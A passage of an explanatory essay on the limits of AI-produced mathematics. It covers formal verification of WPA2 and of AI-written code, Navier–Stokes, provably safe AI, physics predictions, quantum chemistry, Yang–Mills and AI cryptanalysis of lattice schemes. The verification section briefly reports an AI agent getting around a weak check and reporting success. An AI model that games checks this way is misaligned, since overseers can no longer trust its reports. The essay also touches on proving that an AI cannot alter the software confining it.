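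The first repairs rested on informal arguments, and they failed too. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around both their own proposed fix and the one in the official standard. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, with the counters, the retransmitted messages and a power-saving mode that had looked irrelevant to security. They proved that some of the later fixes stop the known attacks and a much larger class of others. Formal proof worked well once the model contained the right parts, but people learned which parts those were only from an attack, twelve years after the first proof.

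### Verified code written by AI

Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 11 person-years, or about 800 lines per person per year. AI is quickly reducing the work required. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and got better results than specialized proof systems had. *Vero* (2026) introduced the first benchmark that requires agents to write both the code and the proofs for entire software projects in Lean.

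*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, with the proof assistant Rocq. The agents may rewrite the specifications of individual functions as well as the proofs. A theorem about the whole kernel limits the risk of this, because Rocq rejects the theorem's proof if the specifications of two parts conflict. The proofs about WPA2 had no such overall theorem. In the xv6 project, people can concentrate on checking the top-level statement and the axioms behind it.

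Errors still get through. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote a collection of security software, and an automatic prover verified 49,280 proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the code to meet its specifications. One program for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one choice of parameters. Another put the parts of a key derivation in the wrong order but passed every obligation. A prover can't catch such a mistake if the specification contains it too or doesn't specify the order. In a third case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

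AI systems also make mistakes when they write the model. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of existing software often omit important behavior, which hides real bugs, and include states the software never reaches, which produce false alarms. Agents also tend to assume a program follows the textbook version of a protocol, even where its developers deliberately departed from it. According to *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck as agents get better at code and proofs.

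By a rough calculation, that bottleneck could be large. At the seL4 rate, verifying a million lines of code would take more than 1,200 person-years. If machine provers cut the work by a factor of a thousand, it would take one person about 15 months. But if the specification were again a third as long as the code, somebody would still have to read about 330,000 lines and judge whether they describe the right behavior. Narrower properties are much easier to check. "No program can change another program's memory" fits on one line, and a proof of it would stop many attacks. Machine provers would therefore be most valuable for proving simple properties of widely used software.

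### Navier–Stokes and real fluids

Physical systems have no specification to look up, so the gap between the model and the real system is usually wider. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws to an infinitely divisible fluid. In a blow-up, a vanishingly small part of this ideal fluid reaches infinite speed in finite time.

A much simpler equation behaves in the same way. Suppose that a speed v grows at a rate of v² and starts at 1 meter per second. Then after t seconds

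v = 1 / (1 − t).

The speed is 2 meters per second after half a second, 10 after 0.9 seconds and 1,000 after 0.999 seconds. At one second the formula has no value. The Navier–Stokes equations also include friction, which slows the fluid down, so it was very hard to tell whether the same thing could happen there.

The equations would stop describing real water before the blow-up. The prize problem's version assumes an incompressible fluid, which is a good approximation only well below the speed of sound, about 1,500 meters per second in water. In the simple example, v reaches that speed 0.7 milliseconds before the blow-up. A blow-up also requires the moving region to keep shrinking to nothing, but after 22 halvings a whirl one centimeter across is only about 2 nanometers wide, less than ten water molecules side by side. At that size it makes little sense to talk of a smooth flow. In Physics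 World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*, the fluid dynamicist Pedram Hassanzadeh says that a singularity in an equation means "there is some physics that is missing".

The proof doesn't change engineers' simulations either. These divide the fluid into cells and compute one set of values for each, so a simulation with millimeter-wide cells can't represent a smaller whirl. Asked how the proof affects engineering, Justin Beroz, who runs a company that specializes in turbulence, answered "not much" (Kovac 2026, *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*). Florian Schaefer of New York University added that engineers use the equations only within the range where the equations describe the physics well enough. Engineers know that range mainly from measurements, and the proof doesn't change it.

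Beroz says that a new airplane can take ten years and $30 billion to develop, and that about half of that time and money goes into building and testing physical prototypes because simulation software is so poor. An algorithm that replaced even a tenth of that testing would save about $1.5 billion per airplane. The theorem doesn't provide such an algorithm, but the methods behind the proof might eventually help improve simulations.

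The prize problem also had a requirement gap. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force, which the official wording permits, but *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) calls this a controversial loophole. Many experts had been thinking of a fluid left to itself. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper arguing that such a fluid can blow up too, but *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had not yet released the key numerical calculation. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, was "thrilled" with OpenAI's solution, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Experts can disagree for years about what a one-page mathematical problem was meant to cover, so a specification for an airport is likely to leave room for similar disagreement.

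### Provably safe AI

The most ambitious plans for using easily produced proofs concern AI. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should run only with a proof that they meet safety requirements set by people. A superhuman machine might have to find the proof, but a simple program could check it. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues said such a guarantee needs three parts: a model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification.

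Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that learns to add numbers in a way nobody understands. An automatic tool extracts the network's method as ordinary code, and a proof shows that this code adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks the approach can scale up. He wants the law to ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

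Unlike addition, "don't help anyone to make a dangerous virus" has no complete specification. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to get. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that one proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

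The objection can be put in numbers. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and that there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall guarantee is then

0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01,

or about one in a hundred. A better prover could reduce the first number to zero without making any noticeable difference. Only better knowledge of the world can reduce the second.

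Supporters reply that engineers have rarely used formal methods because they were expensive, and that AI will soon be much better at mathematics. That is true, as the xv6 project shows, but it addresses only the first number. A better reply is that engineers can build a model that allows for what they don't know. For example, a proof that a drone stays inside a fence in any wind up to 60 kilometers an hour depends only on the wind staying within that limit, not on a weather forecast. The drawback is that the drone must fly more cautiously than it usually needs to.

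One can also choose to prove a property that requires little knowledge of the world, such as that an AI system can't alter the software that confines it, or that a chip runs only approved programs. The model then has to cover a computer instead of a society, and seL4 shows that this is feasible. Such a proof wouldn't stop an AI system from manipulating the people who read its answers, which was Bob's worry in Yudkowsky's dialogue, and it would hold only if nobody tampers with the hardware.

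The results available by 2026 fit this narrower version of the plan. They include a toy network that adds, a collection of security programs, and agents that can verify a small kernel. They do not include a proof about what a general AI system will do to people. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Verified software could still shift the balance between attackers and defenders. An organization with a much better prover than anyone else could secure its own computers while its rivals' remained open to attack, which would give it leverage for as long as the lead lasted. So far the lead is small, because Claude Code is a commercial product and rivals can install a verified kernel once someone publishes it.

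## Asking whether mathematics can replace experiment in physics

Physicists use mathematics to propose new laws, work out what known laws imply, and prove that theories they already use make mathematical sense. Stories about superintelligence usually involve new laws, where experiments matter most, but a much better mathematician would probably gain more from working with the laws physicists already have.

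### Predicting what nobody has seen

Several famous discoveries began as calculations. In each case, theorists already had a lot of data, and a later observation showed whether they were right.

| Prediction | What theorists already had | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune, 1846 | Newton's laws and about 150 years of positions for Uranus | A telescope search that took one night |
| General relativity, 1915 | Newton's gravity, the constant speed of light, the fact that all objects fall alike, and an anomaly in Mercury's orbit | The bending of starlight in the 1919 eclipse |
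| Antimatter, 1931 | Relativity, quantum mechanics and the measured properties of the electron | A particle track in a 1932 photograph |
| Higgs boson, 1964 | The short range of the weak nuclear force | The Large Hadron Collider, in 2012 |
| String theory, since the 1970s | Quantum mechanics and general relativity, both well tested | Nothing so far |

Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unseen planet that would explain why Uranus strayed from its expected path, and the astronomer Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's laws allow, and predicted another planet close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier's reasoning was about equally good both times, and astronomers could find out which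 prediction was right only by observation.

Einstein explained Mercury with a new law. In general relativity, the point where a planet comes closest to the Sun moves forward on every orbit by the angle

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²)),

where G is the strength of gravity, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Over the 415 orbits that Mercury completes in a century, it adds up to 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, which is the observed anomaly.

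General relativity is the best case for the view that a superintelligence could manage without new data. The measurements Einstein needed were in print by 1900, so a machine with the same journals might have found the theory years earlier. But it would still have needed those measurements, because mathematics alone gave no reason to reject Gunnar Nordström's 1913 theory of gravity, which was also relativistic and mathematically consistent. Nordström's theory made Mercury's orbit turn about 7 arcseconds per century in the wrong direction and didn't bend light at all.

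Paul Dirac's equation for the electron was more accurate than his first interpretation of it. For a particle at rest, relativity gives E² = (mc²)², so the energy E can be +mc² or −mc². Dirac couldn't discard the negative solutions, and in 1930 he suggested that they accounted for the proton, the only positive particle then known. Other physicists showed that the positive particle in his theory must have the same mass as the electron, but a proton is 1,836 times heavier. In 1931 Dirac predicted the anti-electron instead, and Carl Anderson, who wasn't looking for it, photographed one in 1932.

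The Higgs boson took much longer to find. The physicists who proposed it wanted to explain how the particles that carry the weak force could have mass when the theory's symmetry seemed to forbid it. The theory didn't predict the Higgs boson's own mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range with a machine that cost billions of dollars. They found the particle at about 133 times the mass of a proton. Many theorists expected the same machine to find supersymmetric particles, which also had elegant mathematics behind them, but none have turned up. A list of famous predictions leaves out such failures, so it makes this kind of reasoning look more reliable than it is.

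String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, has never been decisively tested. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) puts the number of universes the theory allows at about 10⁵⁰⁰. Physicists would need an accelerator about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider to observe the quantum effects of gravity directly. With current technology, its radius would be hundreds of light-years.

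Picking one version of the theory out of 10⁵⁰⁰ takes only about 1,661 yes-or-no answers. The hard part is finding any feasible measurement whose result depends on which version is correct. A better mathematician could calculate the particle masses that some versions predict and discard the versions that don't match existing measurements. But calculation couldn't distinguish between versions that predict the same results for everything anyone can measure.

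### General relativity from a webcam

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a much bolder claim about how little data a superintelligence would need. In the story, a civilization of very intelligent people receives a slow message from another universe, works out that universe's physics from a few frames of video, and eventually outwits its inhabitants. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the time it had seen the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

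The idea that mathematics could replace experiment is less absurd than it sounds, given how much information even a little data can contain. Each bit can at best rule out half of the remaining hypotheses. Three frames of a million pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, contain 24 million bits, and a few thousand bits are enough to write down the basic equations of physics.

The usual objection is that many laws fit the same data. Suppose that the apple has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units at times 0, 1 and 2. The law y = t² fits, but so does

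y = t² + k × t(t − 1)(t − 2)

for any number k, because the extra term is zero at all three times. At time 3 the first law gives 9 units and the second gives 9 + 6k, which could be anything.

One reply is that simple laws deserve more trust. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff made this precise by giving each hypothesis an initial weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its predictions. If specifying k takes 20 extra bits, the more complicated law starts with about a millionth of the weight of y = t². This narrows the field a great deal. Physicists reason similarly when they prefer an equation with fewer adjustable numbers.

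Simplicity can also favor the wrong hypothesis. In 1859, one more planet was a much simpler explanation of Mercury's orbit than curved spacetime, and positing an unseen planet had recently led to the discovery of Neptune. Avoiding this error requires data that distinguish the hypotheses, and a webcam doesn't supply them. At the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton's gravity are less than one part in a billion. Over a one-meter fall that is about 0.7 nanometers, while one pixel of the video might cover a millimeter, so the 24 million bits contain almost no information about the difference.

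Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible if it means only that the right law would be on the machine's list. Someone who wants to build a device needs to know which law on the list is right. A real machine, though, would start with centuries of published measurements, which are far more useful than three frames of an apple. The Mercury anomaly was in print for 56 years before anyone explained it correctly, and nobody knows how many similar clues are in the journals now.

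### The cost of solving known equations

Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, and three years later Paul Dirac remarked that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. With a good enough method for solving them, a company could calculate whether a new alloy would crack or a new drug would bind to its target before making either.

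The difficulty is that electrons affect one another, so a calculation can't treat them one at a time. It has to keep track of every way of arranging them all among the available orbitals, the states that a single electron can occupy. If there are N electrons and N orbitals, and half the electrons have one spin and half the other, the number of arrangements is the square of the number of ways to choose N/2 things from N.

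| Electrons | Arrangements | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63,504 | half a megabyte |
| 20 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 270 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.9 × 10²² | 150 billion terabytes |
| 100 | 10⁵⁸ | more bytes than the Earth has atoms |

A caffeine molecule has 102 electrons, so chemists use approximations. CCSD(T), one of the most accurate standard methods, takes about N⁷ steps for a molecule of size N, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 128. Density functional theory takes about N³ steps, so doubling the size multiplies the work by only 8, but it is less accurate.

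Small errors in energy matter because the speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 changes it by a factor of about 160. Common versions of density functional theory often make errors of that size, so a chemist who needs to know whether a reaction takes one minute or two hours still has to run the experiment.

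Density functional theory grew out of a theorem. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a collection of electrons depends only on their density, which varies over three dimensions of space however many electrons there are. In principle this avoids a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of electrons. But the proof doesn't give the formula that turns a density into an energy, so researchers have used approximate formulas ever since. These approximations made the method one of the most widely used in science.

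A machine prover might find much better formulas. It probably won't find a fast and exact one for every case, since Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that such a formula would solve problems that experts believe are hard even for quantum computers. That result concerns the worst cases, and the materials people want to make may be much easier to model.

The right simplification can also make an enormous calculation unnecessary. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, gives the example of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field behave as if they carried a fraction of an electron's charge. No computer could have directly calculated the behavior of so many interacting electrons. In 1983 Robert Laughlin guessed the form of the solution from its symmetry and its behavior in extreme cases, and he won a Nobel Prize for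 it. Experimenters had discovered the effect in 1982. Physicists had known the relevant equations for more than half a century, but nobody had used them to predict anything like it.

### Materials, fusion and weapons

Better methods could bring very large gains even if people still had to test every final product. Suppose a laboratory can make and test 200 new materials a year, and one candidate in 10,000 has the property it wants. It can expect one success in 50 years. If calculations improve the odds to one in 20, it can expect ten a year. A room-temperature superconductor is the obvious target, because physicists still lack an agreed theory of the high-temperature superconductors that experimenters found in 1986.

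A calculation may show that a crystal would be useful without showing how to make it. Finding a way to make it often takes months of trial and error in a laboratory. Once a product is on sale, rivals can buy a sample and analyze it, so the method of calculation is easier to keep secret than any single material.

Fusion researchers have already replaced some experiments with mathematics. The designers of Wendelstein 7-X, a German machine that confines hot gas with magnetic fields, used computers to choose the shape of its twisted coils, and measurements later confirmed that the shape reduced heat loss. Simulations did worse at the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers. They led its scientists to expect that by 2012 fusion would release more energy than the lasers delivered, but this didn't happen until December 2022, after ten more years of experiments.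 The prediction failed partly because the simulations used simplified descriptions of how the fuel mixes and how the laser light behaves.

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on simulations to judge whether its old ones still work. It can check those simulations against the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. A country without such records could run the same simulations, but would have much less reason to believe the results. Better mathematics would therefore most help governments that already have good data, and would probably widen their lead over newcomers.

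### What the Yang–Mills proof adds

Machine provers are best suited to making a working theory rigorous, which is also the task that changes the least outside mathematics. Yang–Mills theory dates from 1954. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that theories of this type describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists test them with approximations and simulations that work very well, but nobody had proved that the exact theory makes sense. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof for the pure theory, which contains the carriers of the strong nuclear force but no matter. The company gave the proof to a committee chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross instead of posting it. According to Huxiu, the committee published the Lean code on 10 November and confirmed that it had passed the computer's check.

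In a simulation, physicists replace space and time with a grid, calculate a quantity such as a particle's mass, and repeat the calculation with finer grids. Suppose the mass comes out as 1.80, 1.75 and 1.7375 as the spacing halves each time. The results seem to be approaching 1.733. An existence theorem says, roughly, that a consistent theory remains when the spacing shrinks to zero. This gives physicists a better reason to believe that their results are approaching a limit, but they still get the value 1.733 from the simulation.

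Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, but that the proof passed the stronger tests they then set. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also announces the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force including quarks, which would be closer to the real world. Douglas and colleagues released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November without having assessed it.

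The other half of the prize problem, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Solving it requires a proof that every state of the theory other than empty space has at least some fixed amount more energy than empty space. Because energy and mass are equivalent, the lightest particle would then have a mass greater than zero. Gluons, the carriers of the strong force, have no mass, but in simulations they stick together in "glueballs", the lightest of which is about 1.8 times as heavy as a proton. A proof would confirm that the gap is greater than zero, which physicists already believe, but would not have to give its size. The real world also has quarks, and the lightest particle affected by the strong force is the pion, at about a seventh of a proton's mass, so an accelerator could not directly measure the gap of the pure theory, which has no quarks.

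Physicists did not have to wait for a proof to calculate the proton's mass. The proton's three quarks account for only about 1% of that mass. Nearly all the rest comes from the motion of the particles inside the proton and the energy of their interaction. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, notes that physicists have long known how to calculate such effects. In 2008 a grid calculation gave the proton's mass to within a few percent. Neither the existence proof nor a proof of the mass gap would change that result. A theorem that tightly limited the error of such calculations would be more useful, since it could show how fine a grid people need.

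### What physicists reported in 2026

AI is already extremely good at drawing consequences from known laws. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist who collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When Raju's team showed it the official answers to the rest, its responses attributed the discrepancies to human mistakes, usually correctly. The final score was 49 out of 50, at less than $3 of computing per correct answer. Raju said that AI had roughly reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do".

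Other tests had made AI look much worse, mostly because the tests were bad. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that graders had marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). John Sous, who took part, still found that AI agents forget earlier work during a research project and often can't identify a worthwhile next step, problems that a set of exam questions doesn't test for.

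Physicists nevertheless use the models heavily. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Claude in recent papers. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas told Kagan-Kans that he sends one of his old papers to Astra every day and that it nearly always returns comments. This is limited evidence that the papers contain errors, because a model asked to find mistakes tends to report some. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts physics 6 to 12 months behind mathematics and notes that AI has made no generally recognized major discovery in physics.

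Some physicists think the missing ability is asking good questions. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a meeting that Physics World covered, said that language models "generate the consensus response to hard questions", whereas the best physics departs from the consensus. Astra's corrections to Raju's answers are some evidence against this, since Astra kept to its results when the experts disagreed. But Astra was correcting calculations, which is much easier than proposing a new idea that turns out to be true.

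A more lasting obstacle is that experiments are needed to tell which of several consistent theories describes nature. Marcela Carena, director of the Perimeter Institute in Canada, makes this point in Чанг (2026), *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*. The study of quantum gravity, which tries to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, shows what happens when such experiments can't be done. On 17 November Anthropic announced that Claude had solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity. One needed a calculation physicists identified in 2003 but never finished because it was too long. Both had definite answers that people could check, and Anthropic acknowledged that neither directly describes our universe.

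Eight days later, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI posted a 54-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, after months of work with Astra. Huxiu reports that critics found the proposal either assumes or postpones several of the hardest steps. Experts can argue about those gaps, and a machine prover may fill them. But Daniel Harlow, who works on quantum gravity at MIT, points out that no Lean certificate could show that the theory is the right one.

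## Judging what a code-breaking discovery gives its holder

Codebreaking is as direct a route as any from mathematics to real-world leverage. Codebreakers rarely need experiments, whereas physicists need them to learn which theory describes nature. The designers of a standard cipher publish its full description, so anyone with an idea for an attack can try it on a computer the same day. If a machine prover found a fast way to solve the problem behind a widely used cipher, the prover's owner could read intercepted messages without building or measuring anything.

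### The problems that keep messages secret

RSA is safe only while factoring is hard. Most websites and messaging apps also rely on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. A user picks a secret whole number k, adds together k copies of a standard starting point and publishes the result. One small example is the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. If the starting point is (5, 1), two copies add up to (6, 3) and three to (10, 6), so a user whose secret is 3 publishes (10, 6). Anyone can find the secret by trying all the points on this curve, because there are only 19, but the curves that browsers use have about 10⁷⁷ points.

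Most post-quantum cryptography relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking it amounts to solving equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5. Then 2x + 3y = 21 and 3x + 4y = 29, and a school student could recover the secret from these equations. If the user publishes 22 instead of 21, the same method gives x = −1 and y = 8. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors make this method useless.

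Public-key methods are slow, so two computers normally use them only to agree on a key and then switch to a faster cipher, usually AES. AES substitutes and shuffles bits over at least ten rounds, until every output bit depends on every key bit. Its security doesn't rely on a single neat mathematical problem. Hash functions such as SHA-256, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint, mix bits in a similar way.

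| Method | What the attacker must do | Best known attack on ordinary computers | On a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048-bit key | Factor a 617-digit number | about 2¹¹² steps | a few billion steps |
| Elliptic curve, 256-bit | Find how many copies of a point the user added | about 2¹²⁸ steps | feasible, like RSA |
| ML-KEM, smallest version | Solve lattice equations with errors | meant to be as hard as breaking AES-128 | no practical attack known |
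| AES-256 | Find the key | about 2²⁵⁶ steps | about 2¹²⁸ steps |

### Mathematics and muddle

In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the consultant John D. Cook (2026) quotes an old remark that cryptography is "a mixture of mathematics and muddle", and that without the muddle an opponent can turn the mathematics against you. Cook thinks a mathematical discovery is much more likely to weaken RSA, elliptic curves and lattices, which are largely mathematics, than AES and SHA-256, which are mostly muddle. He sees no reason why lattices should be immune.

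The exact rule behind RSA can reveal a key's secret primes. In a toy example, the key is 33. When divided by 33, the powers of 5 leave the remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the list repeats. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 23. Its neighbor 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and its other neighbor, 24, shares the factor 3. These factors are the secret primes. For a real key, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find it quickly. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern in AES.

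Designers can't build all cryptography from scrambling without mathematical structure, because a public key has to match its private key exactly. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are an exception. One US post-quantum standard makes them from hash functions alone, but the resulting signatures are more than a hundred times as long as elliptic-curve ones.

In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a 25-year-old theorem about curves to break SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of the US post-quantum competition. Their attack exploited the scheme's mathematical structure and took about an hour on a single processor core. A discovery about the right structure can therefore lead directly to a working attack, without new hardware.

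Two AI results from July 2026 also fit Cook's distinction. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, attributes both to Claude Mythos, then an unreleased model. One attacked HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on structured lattices. It reduced the estimated work of recovering a standard key from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. The other attacked AES, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that it covered only seven of the ten rounds in AES-128 and needed an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. Neither result endangered anyone's data, because no product used HAWK yet and the AES attack did not break the full cipher.

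Such research is cheap. According to Qrypt, a company that sells quantum-security products, Anthropic reported spending about $100,000 on model use for each line of research, and the person who ran the HAWK project was not an expert on lattices. Many governments and criminal groups could afford that, but they would also need access to a comparable model.

Cook also sees reason for calm, because proving a widely believed theorem breaks no codes. An attack needs a new idea, and he thinks finding one takes more creativity than settling a conjecture. He is right that proving a theorem like the Riemann hypothesis would break no codes, but his claim about creativity has looked weaker since October, when machine provers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with new algorithms for 3-SAT. Researchers have since used OpenAI's refutation to slightly speed up conventional attacks on structured lattices.

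### Anthropic's lattice papers

According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic gave drafts of its next results to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Rumors then spread for two weeks, including one that AI had broken RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers based on work by an internal research version of Claude. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

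The attack exploits a shortcut that makes these standards efficient. In an unstructured lattice scheme, a 256-by-256 table contains 65,536 independent numbers. In a structured scheme, the other rows are shifted copies of the first with some signs reversed, so 256 numbers are enough. This makes keys much smaller. A public key takes 1,184 bytes in the middle version of ML-KEM and 15,632 in FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of similar strength.

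Cryptographers had reason to be wary of such claims. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, and other researchers found a fatal error within eight days. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) covers another false alarm. In August 2026 Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that no repair to Simon's analysis could make his algorithm work. Anthropic published Lean proofs with its papers, which makes a similar error less likely. But Martin reports that only AI models had checked whether the formal statements match the papers, so this common weakness of formal proofs remained.

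The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a panel of 21 cryptographers formed to review findings of this kind. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The new attack, whose scale the panel called "galactic", needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

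### How far the attack is from real keys

The running time depends on two numbers. The degree n is the size of each structured block, and the rank k measures how many blocks there are. Apart from smaller factors, the attack takes

n^(p(k) × log n)

steps, where p(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank this becomes n^(c × log n), where c is a constant. Computer scientists call such growth quasi-polynomial, because it is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential.

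ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. Since 256 is 2⁸, its logarithm to base 2 is 8, and

256^(c × 8) = (2⁸)^(8c) = 2^(64c).

The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For 2^(64c) to exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰, c must be greater than about 15.6, so at least 16 if it is a whole number. This calculation is only an illustration, because it leaves out the rank and combines everything else into one effective constant.

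By the same formula, the attack would take 2¹²⁸ operations at c = 2, roughly the level the smallest version of ML-KEM is meant to withstand. At c = 1 it would take 2⁶⁴, which ordinary computers can already manage, though quantum computers would be much slower. Someone would therefore have to cut the exponent by a factor of at least eight for the attack to matter.

That is conceivable, and the cryptographers who reviewed the lattice attack expect improvements. But they used AI models to optimize the attack before estimating the resources it needs, so the estimate may already reflect the easiest improvements.

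The expected benefit of larger blocks changed most. If an attack takes exponential time, doubling n from 256 to 512 roughly doubles the exponent. With the new attack, the exponent rises only 27%, from 64c to 81c. However, the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA increase security by adding blocks, which raises k, rather than by increasing n. The new attack's exponent also grows with k.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the attack needs extremely large degrees, while the standardized schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. He advises organizations that already use these schemes to do nothing for now, because changing keys or ciphers in a hurry could introduce a worse mistake.

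### Whether the lattice result was alarming

Aaronson considers the lattice result a huge advance in code-breaking but not an imminent danger. Shortly before the papers came out, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that the attack needs a quantum computer, has enormous constants and targets schemes that people usually combine with older ones. But he warned that constants often improve. He had long asked why standards bodies would "dance on the ledge" with structured lattices when they could have accepted larger keys.

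In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) calls the same paper "a total nothing result". Shor found a much more practical quantum attack on RSA 32 years ago, and people still use RSA because nobody has built a quantum computer that can run the attack. Recht says engineers have never genuinely factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer. He also blames Anthropic and Aaronson for causing a needless panic.

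Recht is right about present danger, and the estimate of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations supports him. He is less convincing about the future, because organizations choose encryption now for secrets that must last for decades. Aaronson told Semafor in March that useful quantum computers could plausibly arrive by 2029. AI is helping to design them. Time (2026) reports that researchers at Oratomic found a way to build an atom-based quantum computer using about a hundredth as many particles as before. Their key algorithms performed about 1,000 times too badly to be useful until an AI tool improved them by trying thousands of ideas. A quantum computer that is easier to build would endanger RSA long before it endangered ML-KEM.

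Key sizes are part of the answer to Aaronson's question about structured lattices. A 15-kilobyte key is a minor burden for a laptop but can be a problem for a payment card or a sensor with little memory. This supports using unstructured lattices where there is room for their keys, and the new papers strengthen the case.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since delay would leave people using systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. It also asked standards bodies to prioritize more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already chosen one, HQC, as a backup.

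### The government warning

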